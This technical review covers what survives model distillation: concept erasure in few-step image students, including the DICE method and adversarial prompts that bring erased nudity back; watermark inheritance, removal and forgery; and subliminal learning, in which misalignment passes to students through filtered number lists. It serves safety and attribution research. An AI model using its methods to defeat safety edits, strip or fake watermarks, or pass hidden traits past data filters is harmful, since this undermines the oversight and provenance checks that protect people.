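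Every method left more nudity in the students' images than in their teachers'. But the students also started with more, so comparing only the remaining rates exaggerates how much less effective the edits were on them. Measured by the percentage reduction in flagged images, ESD worked almost as well on FLUX SCFM as on FLUX Dev, and UCE worked slightly better on Turbo than on Large. EraseAnything failed most clearly on Turbo, where it reduced the number of flagged images by 7%, compared with 39% on Large.

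The other detector, SD-Checker, shows a wider gap for ESD. The share of images it flagged fell by 47% for FLUX Dev versus 35% for FLUX SCFM, and by 28% for Large versus 14% for Turbo. Overall, the evidence that concepts are harder to erase from students is good for ESD and EraseAnything but weak for UCE, which had little effect on any model.

### Erasing before or during distillation

A developer with access to the teacher can instead erase the concept from the teacher before distillation, or train an erasure LoRA on the teacher and load it into a finished student with the same architecture.

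Ziv and Sharif compared these options with direct editing, using EraseAnything because it produces a LoRA. No option made a student as safe as the erased teacher, but loading the teacher's LoRA came closest. They tried erasing before distillation on only one student, FLUX SCFM, because repeating Turbo's adversarial training would have taken too much computing power. That test covers one concept, one erasure method and a relatively light form of distillation, so it can't show how well erasure survives distillation in general.

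The filtered training data may explain part of the loss. It contained few explicit pictures, so FLUX SCFM probably got little training in imitating how an erased teacher responds to a request for nudity. Similarly, chat models distilled on harmless questions get little training in refusing.

A student can learn erasure when its training includes the unwanted concepts. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) erased a different concept from each of 12 copies of FLUX Schnell, then distilled the copies into a single LoRA with on-policy training. Attacks meant to bring back nudity succeeded 6.1% of the time on average against the student and 8.7% against a model with only nudity erased. However, the researchers ran Schnell for 12 steps instead of the usual one to four, and the student was no faster than its teachers, so the experiment doesn't show whether erasure survives a reduction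 in steps.

The teacher's LoRA probably worked because distillation leaves much of a model's internal representation of concepts intact. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, trained LoRAs on SDXL, an earlier Stable Diffusion model, to adjust features such as age or to imitate a watercolor. They then loaded the LoRAs, without retraining, into four students made by different distillation methods. The age LoRA changed how closely images matched that feature by 20% in SDXL and by 18% to 27% in the students. The smiling LoRA's effect varied more, at 20% in SDXL and 14% to 34% in the students.

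LoRAs trained on students also worked on SDXL, although Gandikota and Bau support this with pictures instead of scores and had trouble training LoRAs on one of the four students. They didn't test erasure, which is more demanding because an erasure LoRA has to work almost every time, while a LoRA that adds a smile can still succeed if the smile is a little weaker. Loading a teacher's LoRA also requires the teacher's weights, so it isn't an option for FLUX Schnell.

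Erasure can also happen during distillation. In *Score Forgetting Distillation*, Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2024) trained a one-step student to match its teacher on everything except the unwanted concept. For that concept, the student learned to match the teacher's output for a replacement, such as "a middle aged man" for "Brad Pitt". In a small model that generates ten kinds of object, this produced better images and more complete forgetting than distilling first and erasing afterward, but the two-stage method reached competitive results more than ten times faster.

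The nudity experiment used the two-stage version on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The one-step student produced inappropriate images 11.0% of the time, compared with 16.9% for the full-step model after ESD and 28.5% for the original. Distillation without erasure gave 26.9%. This shows that a one-step model can end up safer than a full-step model with a standard edit, but not that nudity was easier to erase from the student, because the two models used different erasure methods.

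### Why the older methods struggle

Training for speed and training for erasure could push the weights in opposite directions. To check, Ziv and Sharif ran the first part of SCFM distillation on both teachers and regularly computed the weight changes for each goal. The average cosine similarity of these changes was between −0.016 and 0.011, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The two goals don't seem to conflict under SCFM. Ziv and Sharif didn't repeat the check for the adversarial methods behind Turbo and Schnell, the two students on which ESD worked worst.

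The researchers found two other differences. First, some students' predicted velocity changes more when the noisy image or the model's weights are altered slightly. Second, the concept direction for "nudity" is longer in the students and points a different way. The table compares each student with a full-step model and also shows the reduction in nudity from ESD.

| Student, compared with | Sensitivity to the picture | Sensitivity to the weights | Cosine of concept directions | Length of concept direction | Reduction from ESD |
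|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX SCFM, FLUX Dev | 1.0× | 1.1× | 0.64 | 1.4× | 74% |
| SD3.5 Turbo, SD3.5 Large | 1.8× | 2.3× | 0.30 | 1.2–3.9× | 53% |
| FLUX Schnell, FLUX Dev | 4.8× | 4.4× | 0.07 | 2–5× | 24% |

A simplified example shows how built-in guidance could distort the concept direction. Suppose a prediction consists of two numbers, and only the second affects nudity. The teacher predicts (40, 0) without a prompt and (40, 1) with the prompt "nudity", so its concept direction is (0, 1). The student has a guidance scale of 3 built in, so its prompted prediction is (40, 3). If its unprompted prediction stayed at (40, 0), its concept direction would be (0, 3), three times as long as the teacher's but pointing the same way.

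However, LADD and SCFM don't train the unprompted prediction directly, so it can drift as training changes the weights it shares with the prompted one. Suppose it drifts to (36, 0). The student's concept direction becomes (4, 3), with a length of 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the teacher's. If η is 1, ESD trains the student to move its prompted prediction from (40, 3) to (32, −3). This changes the first number, which has nothing to do with nudity, by 8 and the second by 6. In the teacher, ESD would change only the second number, from 1 to −1.

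The drift in this example is only a tenth of the prediction, but it is large compared with the difference that ESD uses. Real models have similar proportions. Their predictions have a length of roughly 700, while FLUX Dev's concept direction has a length of about 18 without added guidance.

Ziv and Sharif call guidance a main cause of the distortion, but their evidence supports this more for the concept direction's length than for its angle. Raising FLUX Dev's guidance from 1 to 3.5 made its concept direction 3.6 times as long, while the cosine similarity with Schnell's direction rose only from 0.055 to 0.068. Something else, such as drift in the unprompted prediction, must account for most of the rotation.

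The extra length that guidance gives the concept direction may not do much harm either. When the researchers shortened the direction by running EraseAnything with guidance set to 1, the edit got weaker, and NudeNet's detection rate rose from 8.2% to 13.8% for FLUX Dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% for FLUX SCFM. Before this work, *All but One* (2023) recounted that the developers of another method blamed guidance for ESD's unstable training.

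That leaves rotation and sensitivity as the more likely causes. Both get worse across the three students as ESD gets less effective, so these results can't separate their effects. The Schnell figures are also hard to interpret because FLUX Dev may not be its teacher. EraseAnything doesn't follow the pattern, as it worked better on Schnell than on Turbo. Ziv and Sharif describe their analysis as a diagnosis, not a full causal account.

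### A method for few-step models

Ziv and Sharif used this diagnosis to design Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure (DICE), which edits a finished student with a LoRA. Its loss has three parts:

loss = ESD loss + λ₁ · attention to the unwanted word + λ₂ · ( v(z, c) − v₀(z, c) )²

The attention term comes from EraseAnything, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. The last term compares the edited student with a frozen copy of itself. It is zero when training starts and grows as the edit changes the student's predictions, which limits how far they drift. Training towards the more usual target, the standard flow-matching velocity ε − x, would pull a few-step student away from its fast behavior even before any erasure took place, because the student has learned to predict something different.

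DICE also changes the noisy images used in training. ESD normally takes them from the model's generation process, but a few-step student passes through only a few noise levels, most of them close to pure noise. The sensitivity and the distortion of the concept direction are worst near pure noise. DICE instead has the frozen student generate a finished image and then mixes it with a random amount of noise, so training covers all noise levels evenly. An edit takes 100 updates, or about five minutes on one high-end processor.

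The table shows the percentage of images flagged. The last column shows the HPSv2 score, which estimates how much people would like the images made from harmless prompts.

| Student | Best older method, NudeNet | DICE, NudeNet | DICE, NudeNet, any of five | DICE, SD-Checker | HPSv2, before → after DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 15.0 | 3.2 | 12.3 | 43.1 | 0.2874 → 0.2830 |
| FLUX Schnell | 16.1 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 26.9 | 0.2909 → 0.2887 |
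| FLUX SCFM | 8.4 | 5.3 | 18.9 | 42.2 | 0.2781 → 0.2774 |

By NudeNet's count, Turbo and FLUX SCFM were safer with DICE than their teachers were with ESD. SD-Checker gives the opposite result, flagging 43.1% of Turbo's images versus 38.9% for the erased SD3.5 Large, and 42.2% of FLUX SCFM's versus 32.5% for the erased FLUX Dev. DICE therefore narrows the gap between a student and its erased teacher, but closes it only by NudeNet's count. Even by that count, 12% to 19% of explicit prompts still produce a flagged image within five tries.

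DICE also reduced the share of violent images from 56.4% to 22.2% for Turbo, from 59.7% to 31.7% for Schnell, and from 59.7% to 37.8% for FLUX SCFM.

The loss in image quality looks small, but it is noticeable for Turbo. Turbo's score fell by 0.0044 with DICE, more than the 0.0031 gap between Turbo and its teacher. The drop was 0.0126 when Turbo generated an image in a single step.

Ziv and Sharif also replaced each of DICE's two main changes with the usual approach. Using the standard velocity target raised NudeNet's rate to 12.5% for Turbo and 10.3% for Schnell, but only to 6.0% for FLUX SCFM, the least sensitive student. Taking noisy pictures from the student's own generation process lowered the rate below DICE's for Turbo and FLUX SCFM but visibly damaged their images. So the comparison with a frozen copy mainly makes erasure more effective, while the new way of making noisy pictures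 mainly protects image quality. Ziv and Sharif didn't test DICE without the attention term, so some of the improvement may come from combining ESD with part of EraseAnything.

Prompts designed to defeat erasure still work fairly often. The table shows how often, in percent, NudeNet flagged images in two such tests. Ring-A-Bell generates its prompts without access to the image model, while UnlearnDiffAtk uses each model's weights to tailor prompts to it.

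| Student | Ring-A-Bell, unedited | ESD | DICE | UnlearnDiffAtk, unedited | ESD | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 72.6 | 19.5 | 12.3 | 94.1 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| FLUX Schnell | 84.7 | 70.4 | 31.9 | 87.9 | 75.8 | 45.5 |
| FLUX SCFM | 83.8 | 41.5 | 22.4 | 90.9 | 54.5 | 50.0 |

DICE did best in every case, but its lead over ESD on FLUX SCFM was small in the harder test. A third attack, which retrains the erased model, didn't meaningfully raise the rates, although Ziv and Sharif give no figures for it. They suspect the attack fails for the same reasons as the older erasure methods. If so, its failure doesn't show that DICE would resist retraining designed for few-step models.

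Ziv and Sharif present DICE as the first erasure method tailored to few-step models, as far as they know, but an earlier method had already worked on one. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns which neurons to switch off by measuring the error in the finished image only and tracing it back through every generation step. On FLUX Schnell, this method lowered the share of images with nudity from 64% to 4%, while ESD lowered it to 22%. ESD did much better here than in Ziv and Sharif's study, which found a 24% reduction on the same model. The two studies used different prompts and detectors, and Ziv and Sharif didn't include the earlier method in their comparison.

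### Does erasure remove a concept or avoid it?

Adversarial prompts succeed against erased models, which suggests that these models can often still draw the unwanted concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between avoidance, where a prompt no longer steers the model to the concept, and removal, where the model becomes unlikely to draw it under any conditions. They erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a full-step model, then tried to bring them back.

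One test was a search for an input that would make the erased model generate the concept again. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model ran the rest. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognized the erased concept, and how often it recognized unrelated concepts that the model was meant to keep.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Searched input | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
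|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all four methods appear to work. The other tests show that UCE and ESD-x mostly taught the model to avoid the concept, while ESD-u fell somewhere between avoidance and removal. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to be worse at drawing the concept, came closest to removing it but did much more damage to unrelated concepts.

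Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tried to restore erased concepts by changing the model's internal activity. They recorded how the original model's activity changed when a prompt named the concept, then added part of that change to the erased model. This restored nudity in 71% of images after erasure with ESD-x, 59% with UCE and 48% with ESD-u, compared with at most 6% when they added a random change of similar size. It always restored bicycles but never Monet's style.

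The added activity carries information from the original model, which weakens the evidence that the erased model still knows the concept. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the erased model may be building the concept from that information. Some of the revived pictures also showed only the concept's textures or parts.

Nobody seems to have run these tests on few-step students, but avoidance would be a particular problem for them. A student that starts as a copy of an erased teacher also copies any knowledge of the concept the teacher still has. Avoidance depends on how the prompt steers the image, and few-step distillation changes this when it builds guidance into the weights. The student could therefore lose some of the protection without learning anything new about the concept. Starting from random weights made unlearning more durable in language models, but it would be hard to use here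 because image students that started that way failed completely in Sauer and colleagues' experiments.

The test with unfinished pictures also resembles a way of running few-step models that Gandikota and Bau recommend. They found that students settle a picture's composition in the first step, which makes their pictures less varied. Running the teacher for that step and the student for the rest restored the variety with almost no loss of speed. But if a developer had erased a concept only from the student, the unedited teacher would set the composition. In Lu and colleagues' test, when the original model ran five of the 50 steps and a model edited with UCE finished the pictures, the concept reappeared in 43% of them. A developer who combines two models this way would need to erase the concept from both.

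## Do watermarks reach the student?

Text watermarks usually carry over to a student trained on watermarked text, even though the student's developer never sees the key. The inherited watermark is very easy to detect by running the student on its training text, but much harder to detect from the student's output alone. For image models, the result depends on where in the generation process the watermark is added. Few-step distillation should preserve some watermarks but could weaken or remove others, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

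### How a student learns a key it never sees

In one common watermarking scheme, the software running the model combines the secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary randomly into two lists. It then slightly raises the scores of tokens on one list before picking the next token. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so the software might favor "robbery" after "the bank" but not after "a bank". A detector with the key can recreate each split and count the favored tokens.

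Another scheme, Gumbel-max, leaves the model's scores unchanged and alters only the final choice of token (Sander, Chang and colleagues, *TextSeal*, May 2026). It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate token a number R between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, while "Yes" has a probability of 0.4 and an R of 0.8. The values are 0.31 and 0.57, so the scheme picks "Yes" even though it is less likely. Averaged over all possible keys, the scheme picks each token with probability p. But a company uses the same key for many answers, so the scheme keeps picking the same tokens after the same preceding words.

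A student trained on those answers learns to make the winning tokens more likely. It can't tell from the text whether a word was chosen because it fits or because of the key, so it learns both patterns. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the preferences a student inherits from the key were strongest after common word sequences, where it sees them most often, and almost absent after rare ones.

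This also means that some kinds of distillation pass on no watermark. On-policy distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, and a Gumbel-max watermark doesn't change those probabilities. A company that distills its own model this way would have to run the watermarking software on the student too. That is easy unless the company releases the weights, which lets users switch the software off.

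A mark trained into the teacher's weights does change the probabilities. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a marked Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and a student of the same size that learned from its probabilities. The detector caught 98.2% of the teacher's texts and 91.6% of the student's, at a setting that flagged about 1% of unmarked texts. The experiment didn't include a smaller student.

### Measuring the trace

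To test a student for the first kind of watermark, a detector counts how many of its tokens are favored ones and compares the count with chance:

z = (G − γT) / √( γ(1 − γ)T )

Here T is the number of tokens scored, G is the number of favored ones and γ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a detector scores 10,000 of a student's predictions, with γ = 0.5. By chance, about 5,000 would be favored, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 × 10,000) = 50. If 5,200 are favored, then z = 200/50 = 4. The p-value, which is the probability that a student never trained on marked text would score at least that high, is about 3 in 100,000.

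A share of 52% is too slight for a reader to notice, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the same share would give a z of only 1.3, which could easily be chance. Repeated phrases add no evidence because the key always gives them the same result, so careful tests count each combination of preceding words and predicted token only once.

The term "radioactivity" comes from a 2020 study that traced marked images through the models trained on them. Tom Sander and others showed in 2024 that watermarked text leaves a similar trace in language models, as Chang, Elsahar and colleagues recount in *Watermark Basins* (October 2026). *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports early results. In tests with access to the student itself, the p-value fell below 10⁻¹⁰ when a tenth of the fine-tuning data was watermarked.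 Training with a form of LoRA left a weaker trace than updating every weight, with p-values of about 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻³² respectively.

### Testing with the student's training text

Sander, Chang and colleagues built TextSeal on Gumbel-max, but it switches at random between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer. To test whether the mark would reach a student, they used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as the teacher and Qwen2.5-3B, a raw pretrained model, as the student. They had the teacher write out its reasoning for 5,000 math problems, kept only correct solutions to problems the student couldn't already solve, and trained the student on them with LoRA.

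They repeated this with plain Gumbel-max, with SynthID (the watermark Google uses in Gemini) and with no watermark. The table shows each student's accuracy on the GSM8K math problems, which was 64.5% before training. The last column comes from a second run in which every student had the same number of examples.

| Watermark on the teacher's text | Examples kept | GSM8K accuracy | Accuracy with 1,991 examples each |
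|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 75.5 | 78.8 |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8 | 77.7 |
| SynthID | 2,408 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9 | 81.0 |

The marks did not clearly hurt the student's performance. Students trained on marked examples scored between 1.1 points below and 2.2 points above one trained on the same number of unmarked examples. In a separate test, people compared another model's answers to general questions with and without TextSeal's mark. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, they preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and had no preference in the rest.

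All three marks reached the student. To detect them, the researchers fed each training example back into the student and recorded its most likely next token at every position, which gave 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions to score for each mark. The p-value for TextSeal was about 10⁻¹¹⁰ with the best of several ways to weight the tokens, and about 10⁻⁸⁴ without weighting.

This test requires the student's prediction at each position, which is easy to get from an open-weight model but hard to get through a chat service. It also requires the text that the student trained on. A company may have logs of everything its model wrote, but Pan and colleagues point out that it can't tell which answers someone copying the model used.

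### Testing with only the student's answers

Someone investigating a rival's commercial model would usually have only its written answers. The older approach is to count favored tokens in those answers, which works well only if the watermark depends on very few preceding tokens. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-7B on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a watermarked teacher and tested its output a million tokens at a time. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, the trace was very strong. With two, SynthID's trace disappeared. With three, the number TextSeal uses, the two-list scheme's trace disappeared too. Longer sequences repeat less often, so the student sees each one less often in training and reproduces fewer of them.

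*Watermark Basins* introduces a more sensitive test. Chang and colleagues take a small, clean model as a probe and calculate how its weights would shift if it trained on the suspect's answers. They do the same with the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used in public. Most of each shift reflects the subject and the style of writing, so they remove the directions that clean models have in common. They then check which key's shift is most similar to the suspect's:

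p-value = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

With 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.005 if four of them match as well or better, and 0.001, the lowest possible value, if none do.

The researchers distilled up to 50 students from each of 24 starting models, which had between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters. All the students learned math from the same teacher, again the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The table shows the percentage of students that each test caught at two false-alarm rates.

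| Tokens the watermark looks back over | New test, 1% false alarms | New test, 0.1% | Counting tokens, 1% | Counting tokens, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 79 | 52 | 29 |
| 2 | 78 | 66 | 29 | 12 |
| 3 | 65 | 45 | 7 | 1 |

The new test is much better, but with a three-token watermark it still missed over half of the students at the stricter setting. Many of those it missed had barely learned math. Chang and colleagues conclude that a student can escape detection only by giving up the ability it was meant to gain, but their results include exceptions. Students built on the raw Qwen3-8B solved 87% of GSM8K problems, yet the test caught only 24% of these students at the stricter setting.

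Further training is a clearer exception. When the researchers continued training watermarked students on clean reasoning examples, accuracy rose by 2.4 points, but the new test then detected only 1% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, no better than chance. The kind of test used for TextSeal still detected 95% of the same students, so the trace remained in the weights. Reinforcement learning and storing the weights in 8 bits did much less to hide it.

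An investigator also has to test the student on material similar to what it learned from. In a harder version of the experiment, which left out the instructions the students had trained under, the new test detected 83% of students on problems like those in their training data. It detected 38% on another collection of math problems, 10% on GSM8K, 4% on programming and 1% on general chat. Students are also hard to detect when their training data mixes marked text with plenty of other data. When no more than a tenth of the training examples carried the mark, detection was no better than chance, and it passed 90% only when three-quarters of them did.

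### What a positive or negative result proves

A negative result is only weak evidence that a model did not learn from the marked teacher. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it did. If the test catches 45% of models that learned from the teacher and falsely flags 0.1% of those that didn't, a negative result lowers that probability only to about 36%. The test may miss a student because it learned from marked text in another subject, or because its developer weakened the trace with more training.

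The developer may also have removed the watermark's trace on purpose. Pan and colleagues found that developers could do this before or after distillation, for both of the main watermarking schemes they tested. In the most effective case, the student scored about as well on general tests as one with its watermark intact. The watermarks they tested depend on at most the two previous tokens, so these results don't show how well removal would work against the newer test. Chang and colleagues report that rewriting the teacher's text before training can hide the watermark in a student's answers while leaving it detectable in the weights.

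A positive result is much stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how many models the investigator tests that did not learn from the teacher. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tested models learned from the teacher. The test would flag about 45 of them, along with about 10 of the other 9,900, so roughly one flagged model in five would be a false positive. An investigator who has good reason to suspect one model faces a much smaller risk of error.

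Even a correct match doesn't show how the marked text got into the training data. The developer may have collected it from the teacher without permission, or it might have used a public dataset or web pages that contained the teacher's answers. A model trained on a student's outputs might also carry the mark. This matters in disputes over copying because the accusation is usually about what a company did, not just what its model contains.

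Someone could also fake the mark. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) used a student's inherited watermark to make another model write text that a detector attributed to the original teacher. This worked with Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers could strengthen the false mark without a noticeable loss in text quality. A propagandist could use this to make fake news appear to come from a trusted company's model. It also weakens tests that rely only on a suspected model's answers, since an imitated mark could make a model look like a copy when it isn't. A test on the student's weights and known training text would be harder to fool, though nobody seems to have tried.

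According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, so a watermark test probably can't determine whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers.

### Where image watermarks enter

An image generator has more places to put a watermark than a language model does. Most current image generators work on compressed latents, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into pixels. A watermark can be added before, during or after this process. The table shows what few-step distillation would change in each case.

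| Where the mark enters | How it works | What few-step distillation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Software hides a pattern in the random noise | How the noise becomes a picture |
| Generator's weights | Training makes the generator produce marked latents | The weights that hold the mark |
| Decoder | Training makes the decoder add the mark | Usually nothing |
| Finished picture | Separate software alters the pixels | Nothing |

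Like a filter outside a language model, a watermark added to the finished picture isn't passed on to the student, but the developer can apply the same software to the student's pictures. A watermark built into the decoder should survive, because a few-step student normally keeps its teacher's decoder. It would disappear if the developer switched to a smaller decoder to save more time, or if a user of an open-weight model replaced the decoder with an unmarked one.

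Watermarks in the starting noise are less certain to work with the student. The developer can give the student the same marked noise, but a detector usually has to recover that noise by running generation backwards from the picture. Some few-step students don't follow their teacher's path from noise to picture, so running the teacher backwards from a student's picture may lead to the wrong noise.

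A detector made for the student might solve this. *FARI* (2026) describes a detector that, after 20 minutes of fine-tuning, recovers the noise in a single backward step and is more reliable than the usual 50-step method. However, the single step is for detection, not generation. *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) avoids running the model backwards. It mixes a fixed pattern into the starting noise and trains a small network to recognize the pattern's effect on the picture. With three versions of Stable Diffusion, each taking 50 steps, the network caught over 99.7% of marked pictures on average at a 1% false-alarm rate, including pictures that had been rotated, blurred or compressed. A developer could train a new detector on a few-step student's pictures if the pattern still affects them.

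The generator's weights are the riskiest place for a mark. A student that starts as a copy of a marked teacher has the mark at first, but whether it keeps the mark probably depends on the training method. Training the student to match the teacher's predictions also trains it to match the mark they contain. Adversarial training could remove the mark if the discriminator compares the student's pictures with real, unmarked ones, because it could learn to treat the mark as a sign of a fake. If the comparison is with latents from the marked teacher instead, as in LADD, training should encourage the student to keep the mark.

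These are predictions from how the methods work, not findings. None of the watermarking studies discussed here tested a few-step student.

### Marks trained into a generator or decoder

The closest evidence comes from *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, January 2026), a study of how to train watermarks into image models and how easily later training removes them. Rebuffi and colleagues started with a separate network that hides a 64-bit message in an image's latent, then trained either the generator or the decoder to produce the watermark without that network. They call this distillation, but it doesn't reduce the number of generation steps.

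The tests covered one diffusion model and one autoregressive model, which builds a picture token by token, the way a language model writes text. The table shows the average percentage of the message's bits that a detector read correctly after edits such as cropping and compression. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Separate network | Mark in the generator | Mark in the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
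| Diffusion | 95.2 | 94.8 | 96.8 |
| Autoregressive | 90.6 or 94.0 | 89.1 | 90.6 |

The autoregressive model has two figures in the first column because the generator and the decoder learned from different versions of the separate network. In most cases, the trained-in mark was nearly as reliable as the original, or more reliable. The trained-in mark also had little effect on the diffusion model's picture quality. The model's FID score (a standard measure, where lower is better) was 10.66 without a mark, 10.90 with the mark in the generator and 11.48 with it in the decoder.

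Watermarks from a similar network that marked pixels instead of latents were much harder to train into the diffusion model's decoder. When the decoder learned only to copy the marked pictures, the detector did no better than guessing. Rewarding the decoder for readable marks raised detection accuracy to 93%, but FID worsened to 17.08. The researchers suggest that pixel marks rely on fine detail that the decoder reproduces poorly.

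They then used LoRA to fine-tune the marked generators on 50 unmarked pictures of one kind of object. Gentle training for 2,500 steps lowered the accuracy to 82% for the diffusion model and 76% for the autoregressive one. More aggressive training lowered it to 70% and 65%. Marks in the decoder were unaffected because this kind of fine-tuning doesn't change the decoder.

A mark with 70% of its bits matching is damaged but still detectable. An unmarked picture would match about 32 of the 64 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 4, so a picture with 45 matching bits has a z-score of about 3.3. That is good evidence that the mark is there, and testing several pictures together would give a clearer answer. Reading an unknown message from such a picture, for example to find out which of many customers made it, would be much harder.

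Few-step distillation changes a generator far more than fine-tuning on 50 pictures does, so it might do more damage to the watermark. But distillation can train the student on the watermarked teacher's outputs, which this fine-tuning did not use.

Rebuffi and colleagues also found that the mark gets stronger during generation. When an unmarked model ran most of the steps and the marked model ran only the last few, the detector could still recover most of the message. With concept erasure, by contrast, an unedited model that runs the early steps can bring back the unwanted content. If a developer uses the teacher for the first step and a few-step student for the rest, marking the student might be enough. However, a student that takes only one to four steps has no long final stage in which to build up the mark.

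### Training a new model on marked pictures

An outsider can also train a student on pictures from someone else's generator, just as a rival company might train on a chatbot's answers. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested whether the watermarks carry over to the student. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which they detected each watermark. The false-alarm rate was set at 1%, so a result of 1% is what unmarked pictures would produce.

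| Mark and where it enters | Type of student | Teacher's pictures | Student's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring, starting noise | Latent diffusion | 100 | 1 |
| PRC, starting noise | Latent diffusion | 100 | 1 |
| Stable Signature, decoder | Latent diffusion | 100 | 1 |
| Tree-Ring, starting noise | Pixel diffusion | 100 | 80 |
| WIAR, choice of tokens | Autoregressive | 90–97 | 29–38 |

None of the three marks reached the latent diffusion student, Stable Diffusion 2.1, even after it was trained 800 times on a single marked picture. The marks survived being turned into latents, so Meintz and colleagues think the marks disappeared when the student learned to remove noise from those latents. The pixel student, which works without latents, did pick up Tree-Ring, but it makes pictures only 32 pixels wide.

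WIAR, the researchers' own method, favors certain image tokens, as a text watermark favors certain words. Its watermark reached students of the same type as the teacher, but detection was much weaker. One difficulty is that turning a picture back into tokens doesn't recover the originals exactly; for one of the two model families tested, only about two-thirds matched. The watermark did not carry over between the two families.

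Later watermarks do better. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoregressive model in which only about 2% of the tokens match after this conversion, but 77% of the bits that make them up do. It therefore puts the watermark in the bits, and reports that it remains detectable in both autoregressive and diffusion models fine-tuned on watermarked images. Kociszewski and colleagues report the same result for SERUM with diffusion models.

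SERUM succeeded even though its mark enters through the starting noise, like the two marks that failed. Its detector may explain why. A student trained on marked pictures still starts from ordinary noise, so a detector designed to recover a pattern from that noise may have nothing to find. SERUM's detector checks for the pattern's effect on the picture itself, which a student can learn to imitate.

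## Can hidden traits pass through unrelated data?

In an effect called subliminal learning, a teacher model can pass hidden traits to a student through data that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. This happens mostly when the two models start from the same weights, and the strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. A developer can therefore filter out every visible sign of an unwanted trait and still get a student that has it. So far, researchers have shown this effect in controlled experiments rather than in commercial products.

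### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a GPT-4.1 model a standing instruction that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers in the required format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the owl instruction.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favorite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time.

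Preferences also passed through computer code. More worryingly, students also picked up misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behavior. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Its students gave harmful answers after training only on numbers it generated, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, students trained on the teacher's reasoning about math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. These students also became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

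Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed clues to the hidden trait. AI classifiers couldn't reliably detect the trait in the data, and neither could the researchers when they read many examples themselves. They also put the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and the model couldn't reliably identify the trait.

### Why a small training step is enough

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If the student and the teacher had the same weights before the teacher acquired its trait, one sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

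Suppose, for example, that a model has only two parameters, a and b. Its preference for owls is a, and its score for the number 7 is a + b. The teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 0.4, which also raises its score for 7 to 0.4.

The student trains only on the score for 7. Both parameters affect that score, so training raises both. With a learning rate of 0.1, each goes up by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The student now has a slight preference for owls, though nothing in its training mentioned them. If training continues, a and b both end at 0.2. The student's score for 7 then matches the teacher's, and the student has half the teacher's preference for owls.

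The same argument works with billions of parameters. Let Δ be the teacher's move away from the shared starting point, J the sensitivity of the output to each parameter, and η the learning rate. For a small move, the gap between the two models' outputs is about J · Δ, and the student's step is η (J · Δ) J. The overlap between that step and the teacher's move is then

step · Δ = η · (J · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. In the example, the overlap is 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016.

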